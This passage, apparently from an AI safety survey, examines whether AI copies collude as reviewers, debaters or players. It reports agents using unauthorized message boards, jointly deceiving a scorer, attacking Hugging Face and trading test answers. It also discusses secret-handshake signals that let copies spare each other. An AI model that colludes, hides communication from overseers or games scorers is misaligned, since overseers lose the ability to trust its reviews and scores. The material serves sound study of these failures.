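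Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files. They were most lenient toward bad work, which made their ratings less useful. When GPT-5 reviewed its own code in a new conversation, it had a 99 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen working solution above a broken one. That fell to 92 percent when it reviewed the code in the turn after writing it, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the code in the same response.

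In a new conversation, changing who the prompt named as the code's author typically changed average ratings by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Where the code appeared in the conversation mattered much more. This effect was strongest when the model had written the code itself, and it often disappeared when the researchers inserted another model's code in the same place. Tests that use prepared examples can therefore make a self-reviewing model look more reliable than it is.

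Khullar and colleagues describe this bias as a collusion-like failure in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. Neither the author nor the reviewer earns anything, so it isn't collusion in the sense used here. The bias is easy to reduce by moving the review to a new conversation. Two copies that review each other in separate conversations already have this protection, so the bias is unlikely to explain why the agents in the reviewing game accepted their partners' work.

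### Does the partner have to be a copy?

A model can still judge a copy's work differently from another model's when it reviews the work in a separate conversation. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written them. The researchers adjusted for differences in how many answers each model accepts overall and how convincing its errors are.

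All six models accepted their own errors more readily than comparable errors by other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the others' errors would accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

This could be favoritism toward familiar writing, but another result suggests that the models repeat their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0 percent of cases, they gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. A model that misreads an image the same way twice will naturally approve its first reading. The models were fairly small and generally judged answers badly, so the ratios may not apply to stronger models or other subjects.

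Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much a reviewer helps by its gain,

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

If a solver is right 60 percent of the time and 75 percent of the answers the reviewer accepts are right, reviewing raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. Across 37 models, this gain was smallest when models reviewed their own answers, larger when they reviewed answers from other models in their family, and largest when they reviewed answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family.

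Part of this difference may come from how many errors there are to catch rather than from similarity. A strong model reviewing its own answers has few errors to find, while other families include weaker solvers with more obvious mistakes. Lu and colleagues also suggest that newer reasoning models already check their answers while solving. Models in the Qwen3 family did so in 96 percent of their outputs, which leaves less for a second check to find. Jin and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of similarity better because it includes only wrong answers and adjusts for which model wrote them.

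In the reviewing game, being a copy seems to matter much less. Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a newcomer and kept the reward in place. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model, and in 43 of 60 when it was the same model. Cahyono also ran pairs in which neither agent had any memory of the game. The table shows how often each model in those pairs accepted its partner's work without the log.

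| Reviewer | GPT-6-Luna as partner | DeepSeek as partner | Gemini as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6-Luna** | 31% | 40% | 21% |
| **DeepSeek** | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| **Gemini** | 30% | 44% | 22% |

How lenient a reviewer is depends far more on its own tendency than on whether its partner is a copy. If being a copy made reviewers more lenient, the highest figure in each row would be on the diagonal, but that is true only for DeepSeek, and by a small margin. Small differences within a row mean little, since the pairs worked on different sets of tasks. The overall result is still what one would expect from the payoffs, which reward accepting work from any partner that is usually right.

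These experiments changed the agents' memories, not their weights. Pu and colleagues trained the weights, but the task-setter and solver shared them in every run, so we can't tell whether separate models would have collapsed too. Finding out would take two training runs with the same rewards and tasks, one pairing a model with a copy of itself and the other pairing it with a separately trained model of similar skill. If both runs produced the same leniency, the rewards would be enough to explain it.

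A similar comparison could separate shared error from favoritism. Researchers could collect questions on which a model and an unrelated model give the same wrong answer, then ask the first model to review both models' responses in new conversations. If it accepts both equally often, the shared mistake is the cause of the acceptance. If it accepts its own more often, something about the writing must matter as well.

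## Could copies cooperate because they know they are copies?

In the reviewing game, agents accepted a different model's work about as readily as a copy's. But a model that knows it faces a copy has a reason to cooperate that it wouldn't have with a different model, because whatever reasoning leads it to cooperate will probably lead the copy to cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason. Whether a trained model would act on it depends on how the training assigns rewards.

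### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the debate where a debater loses 0.1 for attacking, two exact copies that receive the same input and reason in the same way must make the same choice, so one can't attack while the other holds back. They get 0.5 each if both hold back and 0.4 each if both attack.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected reward, given that one takes it. Holding back is evidence that the copy is holding back too, so the theory recommends it. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the copy makes the same choice with probability *m*, the expected rewards are

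hold back: 0.5*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*)

attack: 0.4*m* + 0.8(1 − *m*),

and holding back is better if *m* is above 0.875.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the same recommendation through an idea he called superrationality. He argued that perfectly rational players in identical positions must come to the same conclusion, so each should choose whatever is best if they all choose it. This argument applies to any players who are all rational and know that the others are, even if they aren't copies.

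Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing the first player does can change the copy's choice, and attacking gains 0.3 whether the copy attacks or not, so the theory recommends attacking. Two players who follow this advice get 0.4 each, while two who follow the evidential advice get 0.5.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the setup. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a very accurate predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but players who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million. In the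 prisoner's dilemma, the copy's choice corresponds to the prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions treating exact copies as entirely under one's own "logical control" as one way to justify cooperating.

None of these arguments supports a truce in a zero-sum debate. With no penalty for attacking, holding back gains the copies nothing even if they always match, because two copies that attack get 0.5 each, the same as two that hold back. If attacking carries a penalty *c*, holding back is better for an evidential reasoner only if the probability *m* that the copies match is above 1 − 1.25*c*. For a penalty of 0.01, they would have to match more than 98.75 percent of the time.

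Debaters are also in different positions. One defends an answer and the other attacks it, they read different prompts, and each samples its words at random. Their choices may therefore match less often than their identical weights suggest.

### When the copies are only similar

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, worked out when inexact copies can cooperate. They avoided the philosophical dispute by asking what two designers should do when each submits a policy to play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each policy receives a number measuring how different the two policies are, and cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its designer chose.

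Their example has the same payoffs as the one with the shared Q-table: each policy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each policy receives the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and both policies always cooperate.

Suppose one designer lowers its threshold by a small amount *x* to defect more often. Its policy now defects with probability 2*x*, because the threshold has fallen by *x* and the gap has grown by *x*. The other policy sees the same gap and defects with probability *x*. Defecting gains a player 1, and the other player's defection costs it 3, so the designer's average reward changes by

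2*x* − 3*x* = −*x*.

A policy that tries to exploit its partner becomes less similar to it, and loses more from the partner's response than it gains from the exploitation. Neither designer benefits from lowering its threshold.

With the debate payoffs, the same change would gain 0.3 × 2*x* and lose 0.4 × *x*, a net gain of 0.2*x*. This noisy signal could therefore sustain a truce only if attacking carried a penalty of at least 0.2. Narrowing the range of the noise wouldn't lower that figure, because it would raise both policies' chances of defecting by the same factor. But a different measure of similarity could work with a smaller penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of difference can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the other could limit it to. For example, the measure could be 0 for the intended pair of policies and 1 for any other pair.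 Any debater that departed from the truce would then face an opponent that attacks, and would get at most 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Learning to cooperate only with similar players is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earned −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning to do well against each other. In 26 runs from random starting weights, they generally ended up defecting, with an average reward of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar players is the best response to an opponent that does the same, but defecting is better against any other opponent, so neither network would have earned more by adopting the policy first.

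The researchers then prepared each network by training it to do well both against its own copy and against randomly generated opponents. When the networks later trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs stayed partly cooperative, and the average reward across all 28 was about −2.77. But much of this cooperation came from the preparation, because maximizing a network's score against its own copy treats both players' choices as one and so rewards cooperation much as joint credit does. The networks lost part of that cooperation once they trained as separate players.

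### Which answer does reinforcement learning produce?

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. A debater facing a copy is in this situation, because if its policy is to hold back with probability *p*, its opponent also holds back with probability *p*.

The researchers considered learners that estimate the value of each action, as Q-learning does. Suppose such a learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy. They proved that this policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium with themselves. In the debate, the two actions are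 worth

hold back: 0.1 + 0.4*p*

attack: 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

Attacking earns 0.3 more than holding back whatever *p* is, so the learner can settle only on attacking every time. It then earns 0.4, although always holding back would earn 0.5. The learner reaches this causal answer without any theory of causes, because it compares actions while its policy, and therefore its opponent, stays almost the same.

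The result is consistent with the finding that players sharing a Q-table learned to cooperate. Those players remembered the previous round, and Pavlov is an equilibrium of the repeated game if the players are patient enough.

A learner might also never settle. Suppose two copies nearly always hold back, estimate each action's value as the average of its past rewards, and rarely explore. When one of them tries attacking, it gets 0.8, which raises its estimate for attacking. Once that estimate passes 0.5, both copies attack and get only 0.4 each, so the estimate falls and they return to holding back. In this pattern the copies hold back most of the time, and Bell and colleagues' conditions on how often a learner takes each action don't rule it out. Copies that start out attacking would keep attacking, because holding back alone earns only 0.1.

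Learners that assign values to whole policies reach the evidential answer. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge on the policy with the highest expected reward. A policy that holds back with probability *p* earns 0.4 + 0.1*p* against its own copy, so the best policy always holds back. A developer who keeps whichever model scores best against its own copy is also comparing whole policies.

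Bell and colleagues didn't analyze policy gradients, but the earlier calculation shows that a model trained with them learns to attack in the debate when each copy is credited with its own reward.

That calculation assumes the copies sample their actions independently. If they had the same prompt and the same random numbers, they would always choose the same action. The only possible rewards would then be 0.5 for holding back and 0.4 for attacking, so even own-reward credit would lead to a truce. Bell and colleagues make a similar point about Newcomb's problem, which becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor foresees the action and not just the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma likewise learned the action with the highest expected utility.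 Debaters normally have different prompts and independent randomness, so this route to a truce should be easy to avoid.

### Telling models that they face themselves

Language models learn from text that includes arguments for superrationality, so they might cooperate with a copy even if training never rewarded them for it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models behave when told they are playing against themselves.

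The experiment used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so every point a player contributes returns only 0.8 to that player. Each player does best in a single round by contributing nothing, but if both contribute everything, they get 16 points each instead of the 10 they would get if both contributed nothing.

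The researchers told some models that their opponent was "another AI agent" and others that it was the same model as themselves. In the first two studies the second statement was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when it was told it was playing itself. In each column, both players had the same instruction, either to put the common good first or to maximize their own points.

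| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, own points | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The selfish models in Study 1 contributed more, as a superrational player would. But the models that were supposed to value the common good contributed less, which is hard to explain the same way. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

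Study 2 reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and no longer reminded the models in every round who they were playing. Most of the effect disappeared, and for two of the four selfish models it reversed. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 counted "the SEVENTH reminder" and read it as a growing emphasis on competition.

Study 3 put four real copies of a model in each game. When instructed to value the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was told that it was playing against itself. When the models were instructed to be selfish, being told this raised Qwen3's contributions by up to 2.5 points but lowered Llama 4's. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

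Telling a model that it is playing against a copy of itself can therefore change what it does, but not in a consistent direction. The models rarely wrote about facing themselves, although some noted that their opponent had similar reasoning abilities. No model was trained on the game, so the experiments don't show whether reward would strengthen or remove the effect.

### Recognizing a copy without being told

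*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time. The models averaged 82.1 percent accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 percent on texts of about 500 words. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

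Many of these failures came from the models' beliefs about authorship. At least 94 percent of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, and only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. GPT-5 once answered "no" because it was reluctant to claim authorship without being certain. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could tell their own text from that of other authors, but Bai and colleagues consider the reported improvement over guessing minimal. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

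A model could learn from the prompt that it faces a copy, or infer it from knowing how developers train debaters, without recognizing a writing style. Either would be enough for superrational cooperation, which depends on what a player believes about its opponent. Similarity-based cooperation also needs some reliable signal, because a player that cooperates with any opponent claiming to be a copy is easy to exploit.

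Models can also learn to be lenient without recognizing their opponents as copies. A model trained with joint credit learns to hold back whether or not it knows who its opponent is, and the reviewers who stopped checking logs gained by accepting work from anyone who was usually right. A private code requires a partner that learned the same code, but neither player has to know that the other is a copy.

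During self-play, every opponent is a copy, so a policy that always holds back earns the same reward as one that holds back only with copies. The reward therefore doesn't favor learning to tell copies from other opponents. The policies behave differently only when a different model replaces one of the copies, because then only the second policy starts attacking again. A tester who saw attacks return after this change might conclude that the model was a reliable critic, although it would still go easy on its copy.

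### Can developers keep advanced systems from colluding?

In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers can prevent collusion by giving AI systems different training and different roles. One system might propose a plan while others, trained on different data, earn reward for finding its flaws. Developers could also limit what the systems know about each other and give them no shared memory. Collusion would then succeed only if every system able to expose it took part, and each would have to rely on the others to stay silent.

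This argument assumes that developers control the systems' training, information and means of communication. It also assumes that exposing a flaw is worth more to a system than any deal it could make with the others.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the same year that playing different systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code. Such systems could predict whether a partner would keep an agreement, so they could cooperate without similar training or a history together. His argument assumes that the systems have goals beyond the reward for their current task, that a deal with each other serves those goals better than working for people, and that they can predict each other accurately enough to rely on it.

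Game theory supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Oesterheld and colleagues review proofs that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but others don't depend on similarity, so varied training wouldn't necessarily prevent cooperation. However, they also note that complete transparency is rare in practice, and that they knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose neural networks to cooperate this way.

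Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to find ways to communicate increasingly often, which would undermine Drexler's assumption that developers control the channels. But Clark also describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents worked on mathematics problems together. Without outside intervention, some agents began cheating and others then challenged it. This fits Drexler's claim that collusion is fragile when any participant can expose it.

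Self-play follows only half of Drexler's advice, because it gives the copies different roles but the same training. If Drexler is right about what prevents collusion, self-play lacks one of the main protections against it. On Yudkowsky's view, that protection wouldn't have lasted anyway.

### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

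In these evaluation runs, each agent had its own task and score, and METR describes no group reward. But many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and these agents worked together on a general method of deceiving the automated scorer, which would have helped them all. About 700 agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

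METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Some agents gave more than one reason. Ninety-seven cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 cited an assignment from another agent, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One hesitated to end its run early with a very large budget left, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it anyway, so it seemed to have little to lose. This doesn't explain every case, since many agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

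There is little evidence that the agents cooperated *because* they were copies. In the reasoning that METR quotes, they wrote about "peers" and a "collective", and they used the term exact duplicates for agents with the same task. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behavior. METR did not investigate that training.

On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the agents left about 18,000 messages, although collaborating wasn't part of their task. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents as trading answers on a timed test.

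It is less clear whether these agents were in training. Fortune (2026) reports that they shared tips for cheating on evaluation tasks, and that OpenAI called the incident misalignment. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the models as in training, but also says the agents were working on a benchmark. It is also unclear whether they had a shared reward, but they didn't need one, since an agent can raise its own score by using another agent's answer.

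The distinction between training and evaluation matters because rewards earned in an evaluation don't normally change the model. METR notes that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorized message boards during training since May 2026. If sharing answers raised the agents' scores during training, it could have reinforced that behavior.

Neither case is collusion in the sense used here, because nobody had assigned the agents to oppose or check each other. The agents also had much less reason than debaters to avoid cooperating. An agent loses no points when another passes a test, so it gives up little by sharing an answer, whereas a player in a zero-sum debate loses whatever its opponent gains. The ExploitGym agents could also exchange messages for days, while two debaters usually meet for a single episode. A closer test would rank the agents against each other, so that sharing an answer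 lowered an agent's own score, and record whether they kept sharing.

Still, the ExploitGym agents' sacrifices show that a model doesn't always put its own score first. Such a model might begin debate training by going easy on its copy. Training should then weaken this tendency if each copy is credited only with its own reward, but would strengthen it if the copies were credited jointly and penalized for attacking.

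## Does training against varied opponents prevent collusion?

During self-play, a model that always goes easy on its opponent meets only opponents that go easy on it too. Training against many different opponents instead of one copy exposes such a model to some that take advantage of it, so going easy on every opponent may no longer be rewarded. But this training also gives the model an incentive to learn which opponents are its copies, and in one repeated game, training against varied opponents led learners to cooperate.

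### How often lenient debaters must meet

Biologists ask a similar question about animals: when can a trait that helps others at a cost to its owner spread through a population? Take the debate in which attacking costs 0.1, and imagine a population of debaters in which high scorers have more offspring. Nearly all of them always attack, and a few always hold back. If a lenient debater plays a share *s* of its games against other lenient debaters, it averages

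0.5*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.1 + 0.4*s*.

The attackers mostly meet each other and average about 0.4. Leniency therefore spreads only if lenient debaters play more than 75 percent of their games against each other (*s* > 0.75). If debaters meet at random, a rare lenient debater hardly ever meets another, so leniency dies out.

This is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A helpful trait spreads if

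*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is their relatedness, which here means how much likelier helpers are than others to meet a helper. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* uses the same costs and benefits to define a game in which each player can pay *c* to give its partner *b*. In the debate, holding back costs 0.3 and gives the opponent 0.4, so *r* must be above 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

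In pure self-play, *r* is 1. A developer who keeps whichever model has the highest average score will favor leniency unless the models play at least a quarter of their games against outsiders. The same threshold applies to the basic policy gradient if the program credits copies jointly but gives the model only its own reward against outsiders. Restraint is then worth +0.1 against a copy and −0.3 against an outsider, for an average of

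0.1*s* − 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.4*s* − 0.3,

which is again positive only if *s* is above 0.75. With a smaller penalty for attacking, fewer outsiders are enough. If the penalty is 0.01, the threshold rises to 97.5 percent, so a model that meets an outsider in slightly more than one game in 40 should learn to attack. But if the program also adds the outsider's reward to the model's own, restraint is worth +0.1 in every game, and varied opponents don't help at all.

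### Secret handshakes

These thresholds apply to debaters that treat every opponent alike. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described how cooperators could escape them. A newcomer carries a signal that doesn't affect its payoff, cooperates with opponents that have the same signal, and plays the others as everyone else does. In the debate, a newcomer would get 0.4 against attackers, as attackers themselves do, and 0.5 against its own kind. Its average would be 0.4 + 0.1*s*, which is better than the attackers' 0.4 however rarely the newcomers meet.

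A debater could identify itself to its copies by using an unusual phrase in its opening speech. Training it against other models too could then teach it to attack those models while still sparing its copies. Language models were bad at recognizing their own writing, but a deliberate phrase should be easier to spot.

Robson found that the better outcome doesn't last in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The debate shows why. A debater that gives the signal and then attacks gets 0.8 from anyone who trusts it, which is 0.3 more than it would get by not attacking. Own-reward credit would therefore break up a handshake in the same way, but joint credit would preserve it. In a repeated game, opponents can punish a false signal later, and Robson argued that cooperation there seems ultimately inevitable.

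Programs can develop handshakes without anyone designing them. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained three simple programs to take over populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each population began as half copies of the trained program and half copies of one rival program. Two of the three developed handshakes. One of these cooperates twice, defects once, and goes on cooperating only if its opponent did the same. When 13 copies of it faced a single invader, they took over the population in 99.7 percent of simulations on average.

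Programs that earlier researchers had trained to score well against varied opponents developed no handshakes, and Knight and colleagues concluded that the training goal made the difference. This is consistent with the scoring, since a program gains nothing from recognizing copies of itself if games against them don't count toward its score. But the third program developed no handshake despite having the same goal as the other two. It trained in a smaller population and with random errors in 1 percent of moves, and the errors may have made signals less reliable.

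Methods for producing varied partners can themselves create handshakes. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) discusses one way to train a set of agents that play a cooperative cooking game differently, which is to reward each new agent for scoring well with its own copy and badly with the existing agents. An agent trained this way can cheat by putting a plate in a strange place. If its partner doesn't pick the plate up, the agent knows the partner isn't its copy and sabotages the game.

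Their remedy, mixed-play, starts each game by mixing moves from play with a copy and play with another agent. It then switches, at a random moment and without notice, to ordinary play with a copy, where sabotage loses reward. The agent can therefore no longer use an early signal to decide whether to help or sabotage. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) reports less sabotage with a newer method, in populations of eight agents, so some sabotage seems to have remained under mixed-play.

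A developer could adapt this idea to debate by sometimes replacing a copy with an outsider after the opening speeches. With the payoffs above, replacing it in more than a quarter of the debates that begin with a handshake would make holding back unprofitable again.

### Varied opponents can also teach cooperation

Players can tell opponents apart by how they behave, without any signal. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a prisoner's dilemma lasting 100 rounds. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that chose their moves with random probabilities, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. These learners came to cooperate with each other, whereas learners that trained only against another learner ended up defecting.

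Weis and colleagues traced this to three steps. First, facing many opponents taught a learner to work out each one's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Second, an opponent can exploit an adaptable learner by making cooperation the learner's best option while keeping the larger share of the gains. When the researchers froze an adaptable learner, a new one learned to exploit it this way. Third, when two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation until both cooperated.

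The runs without simple opponents also left out some preliminary training, so removing the opponents may not fully explain the defection. But the learners defected again when the researchers kept the simple opponents and told each learner who its opponent was. This supports the claim that cooperation depended on having to work out the opponent's strategy.

The learners met each other in only half their games, well below 75 percent. That threshold didn't apply to them because they could respond to each other over 100 rounds. It might also not apply to debaters if attacking carried a penalty and they either had many turns in one debate or could still see the transcript across a series of debates. In that kind of training, adding varied opponents could make a truce *more* likely.

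### Building a population of opponents

Researchers usually train against varied opponents to make a model stronger or more adaptable. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) described a general method called policy-space response oracles. The method starts with one policy for each player, which acts at random. It plays every policy against every other and records the average rewards in a table. From this table it calculates a mixture of opponents, such as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player's only choice is which policy to use. It then trains a new policy against frozen opponents drawn from that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats.

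In a single debate with own-reward credit, every new policy should still learn to attack. In a long series of debates, the result depends on which policies are already in the population. If most of them follow grim trigger and the learner gives enough weight to future rewards, its best response is not to attack, so the method will add another lenient policy.

Lanctot and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much players depend on their training partners, called joint policy correlation. It comes from cross-play between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. If *D* is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and *O* is the average for pairs that didn't, the proportional loss is

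*R* = (*D* − *O*)/*D*.

In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting its opponent twice with a beam. On one map, pairs that trained together scored 30.44, while mixed pairs scored 20.03, or 34.2 percent less. The researchers then tried a faster, parallel version of their method, with ten levels of policies trained against mixtures of the others.

| Laser tag map | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the population method |
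|---|---|---|
| **Small 2** | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| **Small 3** | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| **Small 4** | 71.7% | 15.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the last map, the loss was 24.6 percent with three levels and 15.6 percent with five. These figures are for players that switched among all their policies. When only the final policy played, the losses on the three maps were 14.7, 27 and 11.8 percent. These results may be a better guide for a developer who plans to release one model.

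A large loss can occur without collusion. A tagged player loses no points, so two players could both score more by making themselves easy targets, but they could also score more because each has learned where the other tends to go. The measure also couldn't detect collusion in a debate with a constant total reward, because *D* and *O* would both be 1 whatever the debaters did. For debate, researchers would have to compare something else, such as how often each critic mentions a planted fault.

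DeepMind used a larger population to train AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes this "league". The main agents trained against themselves and against frozen copies of all past players. Agents called main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses in all the past players. The program could reset an exploiter to its starting point, a model that had learned from human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players.

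A main exploiter repeats the test of training one side alone. If the main agents went easy on each other, an exploiter could win by attacking them, and they would then have to train against it. Resetting the exploiter helps by discarding any habits it picked up from the main agents. However, StarCraft players have little reason to agree to a truce because they are competing to win, so AlphaStar's success doesn't show that a league would break one up.

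### One attacker, many defenders

OpenAI applied the same idea to language models in *GPT-Red*, published in July 2026. The attacker writes prompt injections, which are text meant to make an AI agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It might hide one in an email or web page. The attacker can test versions on the defender before submitting one. It earns reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

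In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in earlier work, where an attacker trained against a fixed defender asked about stealing in 54.7 percent of its attacks and about killing in another 23.1 percent. OpenAI's researchers found that using many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses.

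To test this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers took as evidence that the attacker had adapted to each opponent. Differences in strength could explain some of these failures, since an attack that beats a weak defender may fail against a strong one even if the attacker hasn't adapted to either. Attacks that beat a strong defender but fail against a weak one would be better evidence of adaptation.

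In a recreation of a 2025 red-teaming competition, the final attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of the attacker's direct prompt injections, which appear in a message to the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9 percent of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, up from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1.

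Those tests used attacks from the same attacker that had supplied the training data. Two other tests were more independent. In one, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50 and 89 percent of attacks in classes and scenarios kept out of its training. In the other, it resisted all of the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, once the researchers had corrected a grading error.

These results show that the attacker kept finding useful attacks, but not how much of its success came from having many defenders, because OpenAI didn't run the full training with a single defender. The early narrowing wasn't collusion, because an attacker that keeps repeating one successful trick still gains at the defender's expense.

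### Preparing for a worse partner

A developer can also vary a partner's behavior without building a population. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each agent an imaginary adversary that takes over its partner's role. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward, but it pays a price for behaving differently from the real partner. If the agent's strategy is *x* and its partner's is *q*, the agent maximizes

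min*ₚ* [*U*(*x*, *p*) + (1/τ) KL(*p*, *q*)],

where *U* is the agent's expected reward, *p* is the adversary's strategy and KL measures how far *p* is from *q*. A higher τ makes it cheaper for the adversary to depart from the real partner's behavior, so the agent prepares for worse.

The method is meant to prevent free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. Suppose both players earn 1 if at least one of them does a job, and doing it costs 0.4. If the partner does the job 95 percent of the time, a free-rider averages 0.95 and a player who works always gets 0.6. For the free-rider, the formula above comes to

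−(1/τ) ln(0.95*e*^(−τ) + 0.05).

This is 0.92 when τ is 1, so free-riding is still better. It is only 0.30 when τ is 10, so a player that cautious should do the job itself.

In a cooking game where agents lost reward for moving, ordinary training led one agent to leave the work to its partner in all 30 runs. With the new method, both agents contributed, and they did better with unfamiliar partners. Qu and colleagues then trained small Qwen language models to discuss mathematics problems in pairs, where a pair succeeded only if both models ended with the right answer. For pairs of different-sized models that hadn't trained together, the new method raised the success rate by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. With an untrained Llama model as partner, the Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. The researchers calculated their error margins from repeated tests of the same trained models,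 so results from new training runs could vary by more than those margins.

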